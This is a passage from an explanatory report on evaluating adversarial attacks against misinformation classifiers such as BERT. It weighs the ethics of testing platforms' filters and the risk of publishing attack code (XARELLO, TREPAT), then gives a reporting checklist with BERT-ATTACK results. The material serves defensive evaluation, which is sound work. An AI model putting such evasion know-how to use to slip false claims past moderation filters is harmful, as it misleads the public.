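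The argument about harm is convincing for experiments that expose the public to false stories. The legal argument is less certain, since no specific laws are cited and legality may depend on the country and the test. But neither argument rules out a platform testing a private copy of its own classifier, where none of the test content gets published. The BODEGA paper recommends testing every filter before deployment with real data and the strongest available attackers. With the platform's permission, an outside auditor could do the same and publish the results.

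Researchers' existing access to platform data is a poor substitute. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta hadn't given researchers adequate access to public data. Even full access to likes, comments and reposts wouldn't show how a classifier had scored a post.

Releasing attack software also carries a risk. Przybyła and colleagues defend publishing XARELLO's code partly by arguing that its examples don't transfer, but the lack of direct tests weakens this defence. TREPAT is harder to misuse because it needs a numerical score that ordinary users don't see. An attacker could get scores from a substitute classifier instead, but the attack's success would then depend on how well the examples transfer to the target.

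### A reporting checklist

An evaluation should give readers enough information to judge how far the result applies to their own service. The last column applies the checklist to BERT-ATTACK's untargeted test of BERT on fact checking. A platform concerned only with false claims getting through should ask for the same details about the targeted test.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
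| Task and label | What the texts are and what "non-credible" means | Claims with Wikipedia evidence; the evidence refutes the claim |
| Victim's accuracy | Performance on unaltered texts, with a simple baseline | F-score 0.94, compared with 0.68 for labelling everything non-credible |
| Goal | Which label changes count, and on how many texts | Any change, on 405 texts |
| Access | What the attacker sees and which parts it may edit | Scores, general design and training data; it may edit both claim and evidence |
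| Query budget | The limit, the average used and any practice queries | No limit, 147 per text on average, no practice |
| Score parts | Labels changed, semantic score and character score, as well as the total | 77%, 0.73 and 0.95; BODEGA score 0.53 |
| Margin of error | The uncertainty from the number of texts | About 4 percentage points either way for the 77% |
| Valid rewrites | The share that people accept in a random sample of successes | Not measured for this test |
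| Attackers | Results for several programs, including some that played no part in the victim's training | Eight programs, none of them used to train BERT |
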